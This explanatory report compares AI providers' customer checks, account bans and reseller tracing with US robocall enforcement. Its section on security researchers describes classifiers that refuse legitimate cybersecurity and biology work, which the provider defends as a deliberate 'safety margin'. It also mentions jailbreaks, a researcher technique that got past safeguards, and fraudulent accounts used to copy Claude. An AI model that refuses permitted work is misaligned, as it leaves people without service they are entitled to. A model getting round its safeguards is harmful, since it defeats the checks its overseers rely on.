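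Audits like Fang's are cheap enough to repeat. Once the questions were ready, a check of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model Fang's team priced, cost about $0.67. Such audits could help honest buyers avoid bad resellers. They are less useful for tracing customers, because a reseller can supply exactly the advertised model and still hide who its customers are.

### Bans based on ownership

A barred company can also apply through a subsidiary or a company that appears unconnected to it. Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and since September 2025 it has barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places where it doesn't offer Claude. To apply this ban, Anthropic has to know who owns its customers. But under its published identity check, an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, none of which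 shows who owns it.

The US government has tried a similar rule for exports. Its Entity List names foreign companies and other organisations that generally can't receive certain American goods without a licence. A listed company could avoid this by buying through a subsidiary that wasn't on the list. In September 2025 the export-control office issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends the restrictions to any company that listed companies own by 50% or more. Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that the rule counts indirect stakes and adds together the stakes of different listed owners:

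| Who owns the customer | Does the rule cover it automatically? |
|---|---|
| One listed company owns 60% | Yes |
| Two listed companies own 30% and 25% | Yes, because together they own 55% |
| A listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of the customer | Yes, because the rule covers the second company and then the customer |
| A listed company owns 49%, and an unrelated investor owns 51% | No |

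The rule isn't in force because the government suspended it from November 10, 2025, as part of trade negotiations with China. It was due to return a year later, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed that to January 10, 2027. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, which is in force, instead depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

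If the Affiliates Rule returns, sellers may struggle to apply it. *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks Across Industries* (2026), an alert by the law firm Parker Poe, warns that no commercial screening tool can add up ownership stakes across the US lists. European privacy law and a Chinese law against foreign sanctions may also prevent sellers from obtaining the ownership data. The bureau estimated that suspending the rule for a year would avoid only 245 licence applications, so most of the burden probably comes from checking owners rather than applying for licences.

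Parker Poe expects that cloud and online software companies will also have to trace ownership. It is less clear how far this requirement would apply to rented computing, because the bureau has long held that providing cloud computing capacity isn't itself subject to the export rules.

### The Megaspeed case

The Singapore company Megaspeed shows why knowing who owns a customer and where its chips are may not reveal who benefits from them. In October 2025, The New York Times reported that Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and had since bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls, and the Singapore police were also investigating the company. These suspicions were unproven, and Megaspeed said it followed the law.

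Nvidia said it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found the chips where they were supposed to be, and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Even if both claims were true, Chinese companies could have been using the chips remotely. That wouldn't by itself have shown that Megaspeed had broken the law, because renting computing to Chinese companies from a data centre abroad was generally legal at the time.

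An investigator would have to find out separately where the chips are, who owns the company that bought them, who controls that company and who uses the chips. A site visit can confirm only where the chips are. Company papers, if accurate, help identify the owner, but customer contracts, payments and usage records are better evidence of who uses the chips.

### How easily can someone buy an anonymous company?

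How much a company's registration reveals depends on the checks made when the company was set up. International standards call for firms that form companies for clients to establish who those clients are. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms do this. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries.

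In 48% of the replies, firms didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. The researchers varied the emails to see what made firms more careful. Mentioning the international standards made firms no more likely to follow them. Firms in tax havens were more likely to demand proper identification than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

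The researchers didn't go on to buy the companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later. The experiment is also old, and many countries have since passed laws that make companies disclose their owners. The United States did so in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted US-formed companies from reporting.

Even so, the result points to a weakness that an average hides. If 52% of replies demand proper identification, the chance that all of five independent replies do so is only about 4%:

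0.52⁵ ≈ 0.04

An AI provider that accepts companies from anywhere relies on the least careful firms as well as the best ones. Phone carriers are in a similar position, because their checks on callers matter less if one dishonest carrier accepts anybody.

### What documents miss and usage may reveal

Document checks work well for exposing crude fronts. A provider can find out that a company doesn't exist, that the customer gave another company's registration number, or that a director also runs a company the provider has already banned. A genuine company whose registered owner is acting for someone else is much harder to detect, because the documents can't show a private agreement about who will use the account.

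Providers can spot a front by its usage even when its documents look valid. The US agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, individual subscriptions used far more than their price would justify, and traffic on the scale of a large company. None of these signs proves that a customer is lying about who they are, but they give the provider a reason to ask questions, such as why a small design studio needs as much computing as an AI lab.

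Comparing accounts is even more useful. When 5,380 accounts each send fewer than six requests a day, a provider may have no reason to suspect any one of them, but it can notice that they share a payment method or keep asking for the same kind of work. These patterns can also mislead, since a university may pay for hundreds of students who start on the same day and send similar prompts for the same assignment. A reseller's traffic is also ambiguous because it includes requests from customers who have nothing to do with the barred one.

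A barred customer that spreads its work across several providers may look like a small user to each one. The agencies therefore want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see. Anthropic has begun sharing technical details of the campaigns with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. It has also tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, the routes it found people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts.

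Shared data can help a provider recognise a banned customer who returns with new identity documents. But a reseller's accounts may share the same network addresses and payment methods regardless of who its customers are. Anthropic could name Moonshot because the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. A more careful customer might not have left that clue.

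## How often are honest customers blocked, and what do the checks cost them?

Even an accurate check can flag more honest customers than dishonest ones, because there are far more honest customers. Phone and AI companies publish too little to show how often this happens, and some of their figures seem reassuring or alarming only because of what the companies count.

### Why most flags can be wrong

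Suppose a model provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative. The detector flags about 99 malicious accounts and 1,000 honest ones, so only 9% of its flags are right:

99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09

The same detector does much better where misuse is more common:

| Malicious accounts per million | Malicious accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
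|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |

In the first row, the detector flags only one in every 1,000 honest accounts, but 91% of the accounts it flags are honest. Its maker could accurately cite the first figure, and a critic could accurately cite the second.

Now suppose flagged customers can recover their accounts through an ID check that 95% of honest users and half of malicious users pass. About 50 honest and 50 malicious accounts remain blocked. The check restores the accounts of 950 honest customers, but it also restores about 50 malicious accounts, and the 950 had to show ID because the provider wrongly flagged them.

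If the provider instead ran this check on everyone at sign-up, it would turn away about 50,000 honest people to stop 50 malicious ones. This is a strong reason to base checks on each customer's risk.

### Lawful calls that carriers block

Carriers usually report wrongly blocked calls as a share of all calls, which makes them look rare even when they affect many people. TransNexus' *FCC issues staff report on robocall blocking tools*, a summary of a 2020 report, puts false blocks at 0.2% to 0.3% of analysed calls. Verizon handles over 135 million calls a day, according to TCN's *FCC Robocall Report and an Update on STIR/SHAKEN*, so wrongly blocking 0.2% of them would stop more than 270,000 lawful calls a day. TCN gives hospital appointment reminders as an example of the lawful calls that carriers block.

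AT&T estimated that false positives in its global fraud programme were "orders of magnitude" below 1%, according to TransNexus' *Robocall blocking report reply comments*. Callers it blocks hear a message with a number to ring if they think AT&T has made a mistake. Since the message began, AT&T had received complaints about blocks on roughly 30 phone numbers, and it judged 27 of the complaints unsubstantiated. But AT&T was reviewing its own decisions, and the count leaves out blocked callers who never complained.

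According to Commsrisk, AT&T investigates suspicious calling patterns, and its staff call the numbers involved. Industries that make many calls still say that mistaken blocking is much more common than carriers admit. Some of their evidence may be misleading, because a call can also go unanswered when the person chooses not to pick up. A second FCC report, in 2021, again found few false positives, but Mintz (2021) notes that the finding came from carriers and analytics companies.

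Carriers also label calls as spam without blocking them. The debt collectors' association ACA International cited a study in which 12.6% of numbers changed their labelled or blocked status each month. This figure isn't an error rate, although ACA presented it as evidence of unreliable software. A number's status may change because a scammer has started using it or because a carrier has corrected an earlier mistake.

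Carriers make fewer mistakes when they block numbers that nobody should be calling from. In February 2025 the FCC extended to all US carriers the duty to block calls from numbers on a "do-not-originate" list. The list may include only invalid, unallocated and unused numbers, and numbers whose holders have asked carriers to block calls that appear to come from them. An honest caller has no reason to display any of these numbers, though a carrier with an outdated list might block a number that has just been assigned to a customer. The carriers' trade association, USTelecom, told the FCC that some public safety calls already needed troubleshooting to get through.

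### What a wrongly blocked caller can do

In 2020 the FCC gave carriers two protections from liability for mistakenly blocking lawful calls. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts New Safe Harbor Rules for Blocking Robocalls* (2020) explains that the first covers carriers that use call signatures and reasonable analytics to decide what to block. The second covers carriers that refuse traffic from another carrier that hasn't acted against illegal calls. AT&T had said such protection would let it block more aggressively.

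A protected carrier loses little when it blocks a lawful call, so callers need a way to get mistakes corrected. According to TransNexus, callers in 2020 found it difficult to get corrections and sometimes had to pay for them. The FCC now requires carriers to provide a contact for disputes and a status update within 24 hours. Carriers must also give their own subscribers a list of blocked calls on request. They may not block a 911 call unless they know "without a doubt" that it is unlawful.

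Callers also need to know when a carrier has blocked their call. In 2020 the FCC adopted a rule requiring carriers to notify callers immediately, but temporarily let them use code 603, which phone systems also send when someone declines a call. In 2025 the FCC chose a separate code, 603+, for calls that analytics software blocks on internet-based networks. The rule doesn't help callers whose calls get through with a spam label.

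Tracing a lawful call by mistake usually does much less harm than blocking one. The call has already gone through, and the main burden is a few record searches and perhaps an explanation from the caller. A traceback also starts with a particular suspicious call, so traced callers should be guilty much more often than callers in general. The harm becomes serious if the originating carrier cuts off its customer before hearing the explanation.

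An AI provider could likewise investigate an account before closing it. But its staff may have to read the customer's prompts, whereas a phone traceback doesn't reveal what anyone said.

### Are 95% of bank alerts false?

Banks usually report mistakes as a share of alerts, which makes their systems look much worse than the carriers'. According to Retail Banker International, the estimate that 95% of money-laundering alerts are false "keeps popping up". Another of its articles gives 98%. Youverify, which sells identity checks, gives 90% to 95% for some British institutions and credits several industry sources, including a benchmark from the software company Napier AI. None of these figures can be traced to a clear original count, and companies that sell replacement systems have a reason to repeat them.

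A better figure comes from a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks. In 2017 the 19 banks in the survey reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports with the government, so about 4% of alerts led to a report.

The survey supports the usual estimate only if banks reported all the correct alerts and none of the false ones. But banks may miss some money laundering, and they report many customers who turn out to have done nothing wrong. Still, the survey shows how much innocent activity banks have to review.

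Most of these alerts take up a bank analyst's time, and the customer never hears about them. The customer suffers when the bank freezes the account before anyone reviews the alert, which can happen to someone who receives an unusually large payment for a car they sold. Retail Banker International describes ordinary customers who lost access to their money through such freezes. AI providers can avoid this by having staff review an alert before closing an account, if they can afford enough reviewers.

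### How many of Anthropic's bans were wrong?

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it overturns. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) shows that all three rose sharply in the first half of 2026. The earlier figures come from Anthropic's previous reports, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
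|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase. Part of it may come from people who open fake accounts in bulk, as in the campaigns to copy Claude.

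Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, which is 10.6% of appeals but only about 0.4% of all bans, because there were only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. The share of bans that were wrong is probably higher than 0.4%, since some innocent people don't appeal and others may lose. It is probably lower than 10.6%, which would be about 1.2 million accounts, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal than somebody running thousands of fake accounts. Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

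A ban can be correct even when the customer did no harm, because Anthropic also bans accounts created in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. To appeal, a customer has to log in to the banned account and fill out a form. Anthropic promises to reply "as soon as we can", while phone carriers must give a status update within 24 hours. No AI Lockout, a campaign against account lockouts, calls for every private appeal to get a real review and a real reason.

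Less evidence is available for OpenAI. Its *Trust & transparency* reports government requests for data and child safety cases, but gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company will reverse a decision if an appeal succeeds, but not how often appeals succeed.

Both companies also report to the European Union on parts of their services there. Neither OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* nor the overview in Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) gives an error rate, but the detailed figures are in separate data files. OpenAI counts some warnings as suspensions, so its suspension figures may overstate how many people lost access.

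### Researchers whose work looks like an attack

Security researchers can keep their accounts and still lose much of the service. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force complained that it rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reports similar complaints from other professionals. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports complaints about an earlier model.

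Many of these refusals were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this a "safety margin", and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin helps against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. When the margin is wide, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers unlocks something harmless.

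The margin grew again after Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique over 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Luta Security, a security firm, objected that such fixes slow defenders. Anthropic's own account of the risk partly supports this objection, because its tests had found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and the company described the work as routine defence.

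Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. When a classifier blocks a question, a less capable model usually answers it instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mainly by allowing everyday questions about health and education, but Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

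The 85% reduction doesn't show how many harmless questions Fable 5 still blocks, but one outside test gives a rough rate for difficult academic questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. Nobody running that test was trying to cause harm, but ordinary users ask very different questions, so the rate for them could be much lower.

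Anthropic appears to measure its false positive rates. It says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* that, as of September 2026, these rates were lowest for biology, copying of its models and AI development, but it doesn't give the figures. Anthropic charges for requests blocked in these categories even if the model hasn't started to answer, so an honest customer can pay for a mistaken refusal. The classifiers also screen files and web pages that the model reads, so a customer may be blocked because of something they didn't type.

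OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says monitors for GPT-5.3-Codex sent suspicious requests to a less capable model and might occasionally flag work unrelated to security. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number.

### Showing ID to undo a mistake

OpenAI's main remedy for these customers was an identity check. People who had lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex could get it back by joining OpenAI's programme for verified security users. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* accused the company of using false alarms to lock people out until they showed ID.

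OpenAI said it wanted very few people to need the programme and planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases. That should make mistakes less harmful, because a customer would lose the best model's answer to one request rather than access to the model. Customers can also use a feedback command to report a mistake without showing ID.

An ID check can help a penetration tester who has valid ID and an unusual job, and it gives the provider a name if the account later causes harm. But ID can't show that a flagged request was harmless, so the check doesn't correct the mistake of flagging it. In the example at the start, half of the malicious customers also passed the check.

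Some honest customers will fail the check and have no recourse. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification for its cybersecurity programme or explain the checks involved. The programme isn't available in every region. Even users who lost access through OpenAI's own fault weren't guaranteed to get it back. Anthropic allows several attempts at its identity check, and people who still fail can ask its staff for a review.

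### People who can't show ID, or would rather not

Anthropic doesn't accept digital licences or temporary paper IDs. An ID must be undamaged and in date, and the user needs a phone with a camera. An honest person whose licence has just been stolen, or who is waiting for a new passport, may have only a temporary paper ID. Others have never had photo ID. Anthropic doesn't publish how many people fail for these reasons.

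Others have documents but good reasons not to show them. A person might ask a chatbot about an illness, an abusive partner or misconduct at work, and would not want their identity linked to the conversation. An ID check is more intrusive for a chatbot than for a phone line because the model provider also has the content of the conversations. Between January and June 2026, governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for content and 620 for other information, such as account details.

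The research firm Forrester expects some users to respond to ID checks by switching to a provider that doesn't require them or by running a model on their own computer. Honest users who leave lose a service they preferred, and leaving also makes dishonest users harder to trace.

Honest customers can also lose access when a provider knows too little about them. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, until July 1. If Anthropic had already verified its customers' nationalities, it could have kept serving Americans, though foreign customers would still have lost access.

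### What happens to the documents

Every ID check creates records that someone could steal or misuse. In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 files from Persona, the company that checks IDs for both OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly accessible online. According to Fortune (2026), the files showed that Persona could compare faces with watchlists and screen people against lists of politicians and their associates. The researchers counted 269 different checks, including searches for negative news coverage.

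Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* reports that the exposed files were part of the software behind Persona's website and that the code has since been removed. Exposing code is much less serious than leaking passports and selfies, but it suggests that customers may not know how many checks can follow when they submit a photograph. The list of possible checks doesn't show which ones a particular client uses, and Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations.

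In a worse breach, the messaging company Discord said in October 2025 that hackers who had attacked one of its contractors might have obtained ID photos from about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages, so people trying to correct a mistake had taken on the risk of having their ID stolen. A stolen ID photo is harder to recover from than a stolen password, because replacing a passport takes weeks and people can't change their faces.

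Providers can reduce the damage from a breach by storing less customer data. Anthropic leaves ID images with its vendor, Persona, which avoids creating a second store of documents. But many companies use the same few vendors, so a serious breach at one vendor could affect the customers of every company that uses it.

### Small firms pay more for each check

Identity checks take up a larger share of a small firm's staff time than a large firm's. If an application takes 40 hours of staff time, that is half a week's work for a two-person security firm, but 0.5% of a week's work for a company with 200 employees. The small firm may also have fewer client references and nobody whose job is to deal with the provider.

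OpenAI lets enterprises request trusted access for a whole team through their company representative, an option individuals don't have. Individuals have to supply their own hardware keys, and OpenAI rejects some certified ones, including two TrustKey models, so someone who bought a rejected key may have to pay for another.

A small app maker can also lose access because of one user's actions. OpenAI may temporarily cut off an entire organisation from its advanced cybersecurity models if it detects suspicious activity. If the organisation has given each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend only that user, after warnings and a human review. The identifier doesn't have to contain the user's name, so an app maker can protect its honest users without collecting their identity documents.

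## Did the phone rules work, and does AI have the same means of enforcement?

Customer checks and call blocking burden honest people, and that burden is easier to justify if the rules reduce harm. Scam robocalls in the United States have probably fallen by half or more since their peak, but the total number of robocalls has barely changed and losses to phone fraud have grown. The FCC's strongest enforcement tool is its power to disconnect carriers that don't comply. No US regulator has that power over companies that resell access to AI.

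### Why the total barely moved

YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, counted 52.5 billion robocalls to US consumers in 2025, compared with 52.8 billion in 2024. Its yearly total has stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*.

YouMail counts automated calls of every kind, including pharmacy notices and payment reminders. To see what happened to scams, the total has to be split up. The National Consumer Law Center (2022) collected YouMail's figures for 2018 and 2019, and YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Over 4.8 Billion Robocalls in May 2025* gives a later month for comparison:

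| Period | All robocalls per month | Share that were scams | Scam robocalls per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (average) | 4.0 billion | 37% | 1.5 billion |
| 2019 (average) | 4.9 billion | 44% | 2.1 billion |
| May 2025 | 4.8 billion | 14% | 0.7 billion |

On these figures, scam robocalls fell by about two-thirds between 2019 and May 2025, but total robocalls hardly changed because other kinds increased. In 2024, telemarketing robocalls rose almost 26% while scam robocalls fell 22%, according to Telecompetitor. Many telemarketing robocalls are unwelcome, and those made without consent are illegal, so people who still get several a day may not have noticed an improvement. In Digital IT News' *YouMail Reports Robocall Volume Spikes in December*, YouMail's chief executive, Alex Quilici, said scam and telemarketing calls together totaled nearly 30 billion a year and were growing.

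USTelecom, the carriers' trade association, which runs the Industry Traceback Group (ITG), claims a steeper fall. Its March 2025 leaflet, *Illegal Robocalls and Call-Based Fraud*, describes scam robocalls as "down over 80 percent from peak levels" but gives neither a source nor the date of the peak. Three months later, Bercu, a USTelecom executive who directs the ITG, told Congress that scam robocalls were about 50% below their March 2021 peak, citing YouMail's data.

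The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with YouMail's numbers. If the 0.7 billion scam calls of May 2025 were 80% below the peak, the peak month would have had about 3.4 billion, or 70% of all the robocalls in an average month of 2019. The 50% figure is also hard to reconcile, because it implies a peak of about 1.4 billion a month, which is lower than the 2019 average in the table. Either YouMail has changed how it sorts calls, or Bercu's data began after 2019. It seems safe to say that scam calls have fallen by at least half, but not that they have fallen by 80%.

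Scam robocalls have also become harder to track separately, because releases such as YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) combine scams and telemarketing in a single category. Robocalls totaled 48.7 billion in the 12 months to June 2026, the lowest since November 2022. But monthly volume was rising slowly again, and July's 4.35 billion was the highest in a year, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026).

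The organizations that produce these counts all have a stake in the results. YouMail recommends its own app in its press releases, and it extrapolates from calls to its users, who may get more robocalls than most people. USTelecom represents the carriers whose work it describes.

### Fewer complaints, larger losses

Complaints to the government, which come from a different source, also fell. Bercu reported that robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had dropped by more than 70%, and that the FCC's complaints about unwanted calls were down more than 77% from over 230,000 in 2018. But the improvement may have stopped. Orrick's *FTC releases its 2025 National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) reports that complaints to the FTC about unwanted telemarketing calls rose in fiscal 2025, though only to nearly half their 2021 level.

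The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) groups complaints by the type of alleged violation. Complaints about spoofing, the abuse that call signing was meant to stop, fell 46%, from 53,763 in 2020 to 29,180 in 2024. Complaints about sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list rose 26% in 2024, about the same as the increase in telemarketing that YouMail reported.

Scammers don't need to spoof if they can rent real numbers. Tom Walker, who spent 20 years leading fraud investigations for AT&T and T-Mobile, examined 1.77 million FTC complaints from October 2024 to July 2025. According to Commsrisk's *Top US Expert Slams FCC for ‘Intentionally’ Hiding Robocall Crime Statistics*, he found that 74% of the complaints named numbers belonging to 23 companies, which controlled about 19% of assigned number ranges. If callers had invented numbers at random, those companies' share of complaints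 would have been close to 19%.

Other scammers have stopped using recordings and talk to their victims themselves. Americans' complaints about live calls have barely changed in six years, according to Commsrisk. A live caller who already knows the victim's name and bank can make far fewer calls and still steal more. Bercu said fraud losses grew 25% to 30% in 2024, depending on whether one uses FBI or FTC data, though these totals include scams that start outside the phone network. Walker found that reported losses from fraud that began with a phone call rose 91% between December 2023 and September 2025.

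Bercu thinks criminals moved to live calls in response to the rules. That is plausible, because live calls cost more to make and criminals had less reason to use them while recorded calls still got through. But stolen personal data and cheap voice cloning would have made targeted scams more attractive even without the rules. The rules explain some of the fall in mass calling, but it would be unfair to blame them for all the growth in losses. A regulator that tracked only call volumes would still have missed that growth.

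### The car-warranty calls

The strongest evidence for enforcement comes from a robocall campaign that falsely offered to extend people's car warranties. The FCC attributed it to Roy Cox Jr., Aaron Michael Jones, their Sumco Panama companies and associates abroad, and counted more than five billion calls in three months of 2021.

Ohio's attorney general sued in July 2022. On July 7 the FCC (2022) told the originating carriers to stop carrying the calls and allowed every other phone company to cut them off. The originating carriers didn't respond as required, according to TLP, a law firm. On July 21 the FCC ordered all US carriers to stop carrying the traffic. Jessica Rosenworcel, then its chair, said in an FCC statement that the agency had never before directed all phone companies to block a campaign.

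Everyone agrees that the calls collapsed, but accounts of the cause and the timing differ:

| Account | Fall | Over what period | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| An FCC commissioner | 80%, from 5 million to 1 million calls a day | June to July 2022 | Ohio's lawsuit and the FCC's two steps |
| Techdirt's *FCC, State Action Nets An Amazing 80% Reduction* (2022), from YouMail's analysis | 80% | "Immediately" | Ohio's lawsuit |
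| Rupy (2026), in *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* | 80% | 24 hours | The FCC's letters and order |
| Rosenworcel, from the blocking company RoboKiller | 99% | Not given | The FCC's two steps |

Rupy, a lawyer who helped develop the ITG, doesn't say which day the 24 hours began, and the letters and the order were two weeks apart. The commissioner's version is the most cautious because it doesn't try to distinguish between measures that came so close together.

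The campaign may also have shrunk a great deal before the 2022 actions. Five billion calls in three months is about 55 million a day, but the commissioner's estimate for June 2022 was 5 million a day. If the two estimates are comparable, about 90% of the calls had already stopped, and the 2022 actions would have ended only the rest. Perhaps carriers had become better at blocking the calls, or the callers had cut back because they knew the FCC was investigating.

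At its height this operation made about 1.7 billion calls a month, more than the 1.4 billion that Bercu's figures imply for all scam robocalls in the peak month of March 2021. The two numbers can't both be exact, but they suggest that much of the national decline since 2021 came from the end of a single campaign. No campaign of that size seems to have replaced it. The one YouMail singled out in June 2026, from a caller using the name Silver Oak Loans, made well over 30 million calls that month, a small fraction as many. But one operator could be behind several such names.

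Punishing the people responsible contributed much less to the drop in calls. Fierce Network's *FCC fines auto warranty robocallers nearly $300 million* notes that Cox and Jones were already under lifetime bans. The $299,997,000 fine, the largest in the FCC's history, came in 2023, a year after the calls collapsed.

### Disconnection, the sanction that carriers fear

The 24-hour rule matters because the FCC can cut off a carrier that breaks it by ignoring a traceback. The FCC can remove the carrier from the Robocall Mitigation Database, after which other carriers have two business days to stop accepting its calls. It can also issue a final blocking order, which gives carriers that receive calls directly from it 30 days to do the same. In March 2026 the FCC did both to Belthrough, the carrier that had named itself as the caller in two traces. TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal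 Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) explains that the FCC removed Belthrough because it had certified in its filing, under penalty of perjury, that it would help the FCC investigate robocalls, but had failed to do so.

The FCC used removal on a large scale in 2025. In December 2024 it had warned 2,411 companies that their filings were deficient. It removed 185 of them on August 6, 2025, and the FCC (2025) announced the removal of over 1,200 more on August 25. TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* puts the combined removals at about 13.7% of all filings. A removed company can't file again without the FCC's approval.

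These companies hadn't necessarily carried any illegal calls. According to TLP's *FCC's Enforcement Bureau Releases Order Removing 185 Companies from RMD* (2025), the FCC removed the first batch because they had failed to update their plans and certifications by a February 2024 deadline. Some may have stopped trading, so removing 13.7% of filings could have blocked a much smaller share of calls. The other 1,000 or so companies that were warned presumably corrected their filings, which suggests that the threat works on companies that want to stay connected.

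The FCC has been slower with companies that ignore tracebacks. Walker found 49 companies that had each received more than five traceback requests between April 2023 and December 2024 and reportedly left at least 85% unanswered. By the end of 2025, when Walker wrote to the agency, the FCC had removed 31 of them from its register, after two years on average, and the other 18 were still in good standing. One of the removed companies, Chase Tech, had filed a medical article about hysterectomies as its plan for preventing robocalls, which suggests that nobody was reading the filings closely enough to keep bad companies out.

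A more recent round was much smaller. On September 2, 2026, the FCC (2026) cut off 14 companies for breaking its robocall rules.

### Fines that are hard to collect

In 2024 neither the FCC nor the Justice Department collected any fines under the main federal law on robocalls and spoofing. That figure appears to exclude Lingo's $1 million settlement, which concerned the separate rules on signing calls. Since 2018 the FCC has sent the Justice Department ten robocall cases with unpaid fines, including the car-warranty case and that of Steve Kramer, who owes $6 million for the fake Biden calls. The department first successfully enforced such a fine in 2024, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC’s “Spring Cleaning” Initiative Signals More Robocall Enforcement Activity Ahead*.

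In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's system of fines by eight votes to one, because the fines aren't binding. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that a company has to pay only if the Justice Department sues and wins a jury trial, in which the FCC's findings carry no weight. Until then the company owes no interest, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings. The Research Service expects that more companies may now decline to pay and wait to see whether the government sues.

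Large carriers may pay anyway to protect their reputations, but a small company with a rented server has little reason to. The FCC's base fine for a false database filing has been $10,000 since February 2026, according to Lerman Senter's *Enhanced Forfeitures for Robocall Mitigation Database Violations to Take Effect*, but losing its listing is the greater threat to such a company.

### One prosecution referral, or eight?

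Bercu told Congress that most of the callers the ITG identifies are criminals whom fines don't deter, and asked for more prosecutions. According to Commsrisk, the FCC referred only one robocall crime to the Attorney General in 2024.

The FCC's own report doesn't contain that number. The TRACED Act requires the agency to send the Attorney General evidence of deliberate, repeated robocall violations and to publish how many times it did so. The FCC wrote that in 2024 it "coordinated with the DOJ on eight matters", involving callers who had impersonated banks, charities and the police, among others. The "one" may come from Kramer's case, the only 2024 referral that the report lists by name, which the FCC made on December 3 to collect an unpaid fine.

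The claim of a single referral for prosecution is therefore doubtful, but the report doesn't refute it. "Coordinated" could mean anything from handing over a complete file to answering a phone call, and the FCC doesn't say whether any of the eight matters led to charges. The FCC published these figures on December 23, 2025, almost a year after the period they cover. It also stopped issuing its quarterly reports on tracebacks after 2024, which has made it harder for outsiders to see which traced companies it pursues.

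### Which of these powers exist for AI

| | Phone companies | AI companies in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing body | The ITG, registered with the FCC | None |
| Duty to answer a trace | Within 24 hours | None; investigators rely on subpoenas, warrants or goodwill |
| Register | Over 11,000 filings, covering every kind of carrier | Large model developers in New York; no register of resellers |
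| Power to make others cut a company off | Database removals and blocking orders | Sanctions and export controls against certain foreign companies and people |
| Fines | For breaking customer-check, signing and tracing rules | For breaking export or safety-reporting rules |

Model providers can cut off their own customers without a regulator's permission. Anthropic bans millions of accounts without the notices and waiting periods that the FCC must observe. But each ban applies only to Anthropic's services, while an FCC removal binds every carrier in the country. A reseller that Anthropic has expelled can buy from OpenAI the same day, and OpenAI has no duty to refuse it or to find out about the ban.

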